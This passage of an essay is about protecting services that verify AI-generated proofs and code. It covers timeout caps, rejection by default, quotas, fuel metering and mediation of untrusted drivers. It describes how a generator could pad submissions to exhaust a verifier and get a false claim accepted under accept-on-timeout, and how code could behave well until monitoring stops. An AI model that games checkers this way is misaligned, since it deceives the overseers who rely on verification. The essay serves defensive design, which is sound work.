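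There are two main ways to shorten a formal proof. A program can trace the theorem's dependencies and delete everything else, which leaves the argument unchanged. The other way is to rewrite the proof with a more direct argument or more general lemmas. A reduction this large probably required rewriting, since deletion alone would be enough only if more than 99% of the original had been unused.

The generator is in the best position to shorten the proof. It has, or can work out, the reason for each part, and it only has to do so once, whereas everyone who checks the long version has to process its full length. Dozens of people were rebuilding the same 175,187 modules, so any reduction in the proof would have reduced the work for each of them.

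When the service asks for a proof that is easier to check, it should set a target in checker steps rather than lines. A proof with fewer lines usually leaves less to store and read, but a generator could replace 1,000 lines of reasoning with a single `decide` that runs for hours. The service should also set separate limits on the size of the export and the memory needed to check it. The generator can then run the same checker to test whether the new proof meets the target before submitting it.

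## Hard limits and rejection by default: what the cases share and where they differ

All but one of these systems set a limit, but not always on the work of checking:

| System | Who does the checking | Unit counted | Cap | At the cap | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java verifier, 2003 | the user or server loading the code | bytes of code | 65,536 per method | the JVM rejects the method | an archive can hold many slow methods |
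| Linux eBPF verifier | the machine loading the program | instructions processed | 1,000,000 per program | the kernel refuses the program | some analysis runs outside the count |
| Dafny and Nagini, as used by Ma and colleagues | the developer training the model | seconds | 30 or 90 per check | the check counts as a failure | each trivial variant gets a new allowance |
| Ethereum | every node, though the sender pays a fee | gas | one limit per block | other transactions wait for a later block | some gas prices were far too low |
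| SAT certificates, in the benchmark by Shu and colleagues | the benchmark's operator | bytes and seconds | 16 MiB and 180 seconds | the attempt fails | many ordinary certificates are larger |
| lean4lean, on the Riemann proof | volunteers | checker steps | whatever the operator sets | unknown, unless the operator raises the cap | five honest modules needed a higher cap |
| Comparator | the service's operator | none | none | – | the operator has to add limits |

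Of these, only Ethereum suffered a documented attack on checking time. The slow Java methods and the eBPF test program were demonstrations, and the slow Lean modules came from a proof written in good faith.

Most of the caps apply to a single item, so a generator can get around them by sending more items. Ethereum's cap applies to a block, and the network adds blocks at a fairly steady rate, so the cap also limits the total work per minute. Attackers had to exploit underpriced instructions instead. Ethereum is also the only system in the table that charges the generator. In the others, someone who has written one slow submission can produce another with almost no effort.

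### What to do with an unknown result

When a check stops at the cap, the service can accept the submission, accept it and monitor it, send it to a human, or reject it.

If a verifier accepts submissions when the check times out, a generator can get a false claim accepted without finding a flaw in the verifier, by padding the submission until time runs out. An attacker's slow submissions can also use up the day's machine time. The service then accepts everything that arrives afterwards, including false claims from generators that had no part in the attack.

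Monitoring limits harm only if someone can undo the harm. Between acceptance and discovery, the generator's code has enough time to delete a database or send out a password. The code can also behave well until the monitoring stops. Mathematical proofs offer little to monitor, since a false lemma doesn't crash anything. The work of monitoring also adds up, because accepted code may run for years, whereas a check happens once.

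Human review is the easiest of the four to overload. Ten reviewers who work eight hours a day and spend half an hour on each submission can review 160 a day. With a ten-minute cap, a generator can fill their day with 160 timeouts, which take only about 27 hours of processor time. Honest submissions can also overload them. If 10,000 arrive each day and 2% time out, reviewers receive 200 a day and never catch up. If tired reviewers start approving submissions to clear the queue, the system is accepting unknowns again.

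Some submissions are also far too long for a person to read. Mint reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need about four years of full-time work to read them.

People can respond quickly when a flaw is easy to see. In *MENTA v6* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat site, a newcomer announced a complete formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, another user quoted a line of the code labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. Even a five-minute review takes a volunteer's time, and an AI model can write such announcements faster than volunteers can answer them. In another thread, Rute (2025) argued that the community should state clearly what it expects from anyone who claims to have proved a theorem in Lean. He also wanted challenge files that work with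 Comparator and import nothing from outside Mathlib. The claimant would then do the preparation, and a machine would do the first check.

Rejection by default means that a submission fails if verification times out, so a generator can't get a false claim accepted by exhausting the verifier. The timeout can still delay other people's work, which a rival might want.

The service should still record whether it refused something because it was wrong or because the check didn't finish. Lean Kernel Arena is a site that compares Lean checkers. Its page *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site reports every nanoda failure as "rejected", whatever the cause. The site also raises nanoda's stack memory from 16 to 256 MiB per thread, because some tests need more than 16. Without that change, a valid proof that ran out of stack would apparently get the same label as a false one. By contrast, *Checker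 "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker that "declines" proofs with features it doesn't support, and the site marks that checker's timeouts separately. An author who knows that a proof timed out can look for a version that is faster to check instead of looking for a mistake.

### A hypothetical daily budget

Consider a service with 1,000 core-hours a day, which is about 42 processor cores running continuously. It receives 10,000 honest submissions a day, each taking 60 seconds on average, and stops every check after ten minutes. All of these figures are hypothetical. In seconds of processor time, the number of submissions that must run to the cap to use up the rest of the budget is:

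```
(budget − honest load) / cap  =  (3,600,000 − 600,000) / 600  =  5,000
```

That is one submission every 17 seconds. If an attacker sends 10,000 instead, the service receives 6.6 million seconds of work but can do only 3.6 million. If honest and hostile submissions arrive evenly mixed in a first-come queue, they get through at the same rate, so only about 5,450 of the honest ones finish that day. The rest wait, and the backlog grows by 833 core-hours each day of the attack.

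The formula counts processor time whether or not a submission passes, so one that passes after 599 seconds uses nearly as much of the budget as one that times out. An attacker could therefore exhaust the budget with 5,000 slow but valid proofs.

Lowering the cap increases the number of submissions an attacker needs, but what it does to honest users depends on how their checking times are spread. For example, an average of 60 seconds could come from 7,000 submissions that take 10 seconds, 2,000 that take 90, 800 that take 290 and 200 that take 590. The service still spends time on the submissions it refuses, up to the cap:

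| Cap | Honest load (seconds) | Submissions that exhaust the budget | Honest submissions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 600,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 542,000 | about 10,200 | 200 |
| 2 minutes | 370,000 | about 26,900 | 1,000 |
| 30 seconds | 160,000 | about 114,700 | 3,000 |

With a 30-second limit, the attacker needs 23 times as many submissions as with a ten-minute limit, but the service refuses 30% of its honest work. The shorter limit helps if each slow submission takes effort to produce, and much less if a script can keep resending the same file with one name changed.

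A lower cap also puts more honest submissions close to the limit, where proof instability is more likely to get them rejected. Submissions that take 290 seconds pass under a five-minute cap, but some would probably fail after a harmless edit that makes the solver search 4% longer.

### Quotas, retries and charges

A quota limits how much checking each source can request. It should count processor time rather than submissions, because 20 submissions that each reach the ten-minute cap would still take more than three hours to check.

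If the 10,000 honest submissions come equally from 500 sources, each source uses an average of 20 minutes of processor time a day. A one-hour daily quota is three times that. The 500 quotas total 500 core-hours, so these sources couldn't exhaust the service even if they all used their full quotas. The service should reserve the full ten minutes from a source's quota before each check starts and return whatever the check doesn't use. Otherwise, a source with one second left could start hundreds of checks at once.

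An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. It would take 834 accounts with one hour each to use up the 833 core-hours left over from honest work, which is easy if accounts are free. The service could require a payment or proof of identity. It could also make all new accounts share a fixed pool of, say, 100 core-hours. Thousands of fake accounts would then compete only with each other and with honest newcomers, who would have to wait.

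Retries need a limit because an honest author often has a reason to try again. If each reworded version of an unstable proof has an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts will pass 87.5% of the time, and a fourth attempt adds only about six percentage points. After that, fixing the proof makes more sense. Comparing files doesn't catch reworded retries, but if the service writes the specification itself, as with a Comparator challenge, it can count each source's attempts at that specification.

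Charging for checks gives the generator a reason to keep them short. But a price that only covers the cost of the machines may not deter an attacker. At a hypothetical five cents per core-hour, the 5,000 capped submissions would cost the attacker about $42. The service would recover its costs, but honest users would still have to wait. A price that rises as the machines fill up would deter attackers better, though it would also price out poorer honest users.

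The unit also matters for billing. Wasmtime is a program that runs code in the portable WebAssembly format. Fallin (2024), one of its developers, warns against billing by clock time because the amount of work done in a given time is unpredictable when other programs share the machine. He recommends billing by "fuel", which Wasmtime uses up as it executes instructions.

Ethereum already meters and charges for computation, and someone has written a Lean proof checker for it. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"*, accepting a proof is a metered execution that anyone can replay on a compatible network. At 61.6 kB, the checker exceeds Ethereum's current contract size limit, so it needs a network with a higher limit.

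### A cap that authors can test in advance

A deterministic cap lets an author find out before submitting whether the check will finish, by running the same verifier with the same limit. This makes a strict policy much more tolerable, because a careful author never loses part of a quota to a timeout. The service can also treat repeated timeouts from one source as a sign that something is wrong.

Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes how the two kinds of limit differ. A program given the same amount of fuel always stops at the same instruction if nothing else about it varies between runs. The other limit is clock-like and based on periods called epochs. A program limited to one epoch might stop at one place on the first run, stop later on the second and finish on the third, so its author would learn very little from a single test.

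Available memory can also vary between runs. A check might finish on the author's machine but fail on the service's because another program has taken the memory it needs. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* suggests allocating the maximum amount before the program starts, so that any failure happens then.

Counting every instruction takes extra work. In a proposal for a lower-overhead method, the developer pepyakin reported a slowdown of 15–40% for fuel, compared with Wasmtime's estimate of about 10% for epochs. At a 40% slowdown, the 1,000 core-hours in the example would do the work of about 714. Verifiers that already count their own steps, as Z3 does, avoid most of this overhead but still need an outer time limit for the stages that the count misses.

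The author needs to know the cap and the verifier's exact version and settings, and should leave some room below the cap. One of Meta's eBPF programs needed 74% more instructions after a verifier update. An increase that large would put any program over the cap if it had previously used more than about 57% of it. A service can reduce this problem by announcing each new version early and letting authors test against it.

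An attacker can also learn from a published cap how slow a valid submission can be. But they could find that out anyway by sending a few submissions, and a quota counts successful checks as well as failed ones.

### Objections to strict caps

A fixed cap refuses some useful work, as Probst and colleagues warned. Many authors can make their submissions easier to check by adding a certificate, dividing the proof into lemmas or finding a more direct argument, as Anthropic did with the Riemann proof. But not everyone has Anthropic's resources, and some true statements may have no short proof. Refusing those is a loss that the service can keep small, but not eliminate, by setting the cap from the measured times of honest submissions.

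Pressure for exceptions will also grow. Everyone who looks at a case like the five lean4lean modules will want to raise the limit, and in that case they were right to. But an exception for one author can lead the next to expect the same, and a manager under a deadline may accept an unknown result "just this once", even though urgent cases are often the ones where a mistake would do the most damage.

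A service can allow a limited amount of extra checking time but never accept a submission without a finished check. Extra time costs money but leaves the standard of proof unchanged, while unchecked acceptance gives it up. In the example, the service could reserve 100 core-hours a day for ten checks of up to ten hours each. It would then take 4,400 capped submissions, rather than 5,000, to exhaust the rest of the budget. A human could decide who gets the ten places, since that takes much less time than deciding whether a proof is correct. The Linux developers took the simpler approach of raising the instruction limit for everyone.

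The hardest objection to answer is that generators may drift towards whatever is easy to verify. If a model gets no reward when verification times out, it may learn to avoid algorithms with difficult proofs, even when they are better. Breen and colleagues tested slow Dafny programs that show what can go wrong, but their experiment didn't isolate the effect of a checking cap, so it doesn't show how strong the drift would be.

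The service can partly fix this by writing the specification itself and testing the other things that matter, such as running time. This doesn't cover qualities that nobody thought to specify, so a team that uses verified code should occasionally compare it with the best unverified solution to the same problem to see what it is giving up.

### Restricting what unverified code can do

A system can run code without first deciding whether it is correct, if it gives the code no direct control over anything important. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) propose this in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* for code that an AI model regenerates repeatedly. Their workshop position paper includes no implementation or measurements.

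Their example is a device driver, the program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware such as a disk. The generated driver can only propose commands. A small trusted program, called the mediator, checks each command and carries it out:

1. The mediator gives the driver a request from the kernel.
2. The driver asks to see the state it needs, such as which places in the disk's queue are free. With the answer comes a token that it can't forge and can use only once.
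3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token.
4. The mediator compares the command with the original request and with the specification.
5. If they agree, the mediator sends the command to the disk and records the result. Otherwise nothing happens.

Suppose the kernel requests a write of eight blocks starting at block 100, but the driver's command would write them starting at block 200. Block 200 is a legal address and the data comes from the right place, so a permissions check alone would allow the command. The mediator compares the command with the original request and, because the addresses differ, rejects it before it can overwrite anything.

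The mediator only compares a few numbers, so this check takes little work no matter how complicated the driver is or how long a proof of its correctness would take. The mediator also stays the same when the model writes a new driver, whereas a proof covers only one version.

Mediation only works under certain conditions. Hu and colleagues list six:

- **Legibility:** each command shows which operation it belongs to.
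- **Spec-input observability:** the mediator can see everything the specification depends on.
- **Correlatability:** the mediator can group commands by operation and put them in order.
- **Completeness:** the code has no way to change anything except through the mediator.
- **Outcome enumerability:** the specification lists every result that a command can return.
- **Explicit durability:** saving data so that it survives a crash is a separate command, which the mediator can check.

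A file system that writes raw blocks to a disk fails the first three. The same block write could be part of creating a folder, deleting one or corrupting one. The mediator would have to rebuild much of the file system's logic to tell which.

The total work isn't necessarily lower either. If each comparison took a microsecond, 600 million commands would take as long to check as one ten-minute proof. A disk that handles 100,000 commands a second would reach that number in 100 minutes. These speeds are assumptions, since Hu and colleagues took no measurements. They illustrate how the work of checking grows with use, but a generator can't make a single comparison run for hours.

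A hostile driver can still cause delays, because the guarantee doesn't cover availability. Hu and colleagues note that it could propose nothing or keep asking for new information without acting on it, and they say a deployment needs a deadline, a budget or a fallback. A deadline would be another hard cap, this time on running code.

When a check on code times out, a verification service can use mediation to run the code without trusting it, as long as the six conditions hold. Unlike accepting the code and monitoring it, mediation stops a bad command before it takes effect. Mediation doesn't help with a mathematical proof, where the only goal is to learn whether the theorem is true.

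### Fuel limits in TrustMee

In some systems, the checking code itself comes from an untrusted source. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for remote attestation, in which a computer sends evidence of what software it is running to a distant verifier. Each hardware maker uses its own format for this evidence, so a verifier normally needs separate code for every format. TrustMee lets the sender supply or name that code as a WebAssembly component, which the verifier runs in a sandbox.

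A hostile component could run forever or declare false evidence valid. TrustMee handles these problems separately. To stop endless runs, Wasmtime deducts fuel from a fixed budget for each WebAssembly instruction executed. If the fuel runs out, TrustMee aborts the component and rejects the request. To deal with false approvals, TrustMee records the component's hash (a short fingerprint of its code) and, if the component is signed, the signer's public key. The operator's policy then determines whether to trust the component. TrustMee doesn't use the component's own claims to choose that policy.

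The operator gives each trusted signer an execution policy, which sets the fuel budget for that signer's components and whether they may use the network. Components with no signature, or with one from an unknown signer, get a small budget and no network access. This is a sensible way to handle exceptions, because it lets the operator give trusted signers more fuel without letting an unsigned component raise its own limit.

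Sadri Sinaki and colleagues say that fuel limits one run but doesn't stop someone from sending endless requests. To prevent that, the surrounding service has to limit how many requests it accepts.

Compilation also needs its own limit. Wasmtime has to translate a new component into machine code before running it. This took about 514 milliseconds for the AMD component and 272 for one of the Intel components. Fuel counts only executed instructions, so it can't limit this stage. TrustMee saves the compiled code for reuse, but an attacker could force a new compilation each time by changing one byte. The components are about 3 to 4 MB, so this would take a fair amount of bandwidth, though a component designed to compile slowly might need less. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues didn't test such an attack. An operator could limit its effect by capping component size and compilation time and counting both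 against the sender's quota.
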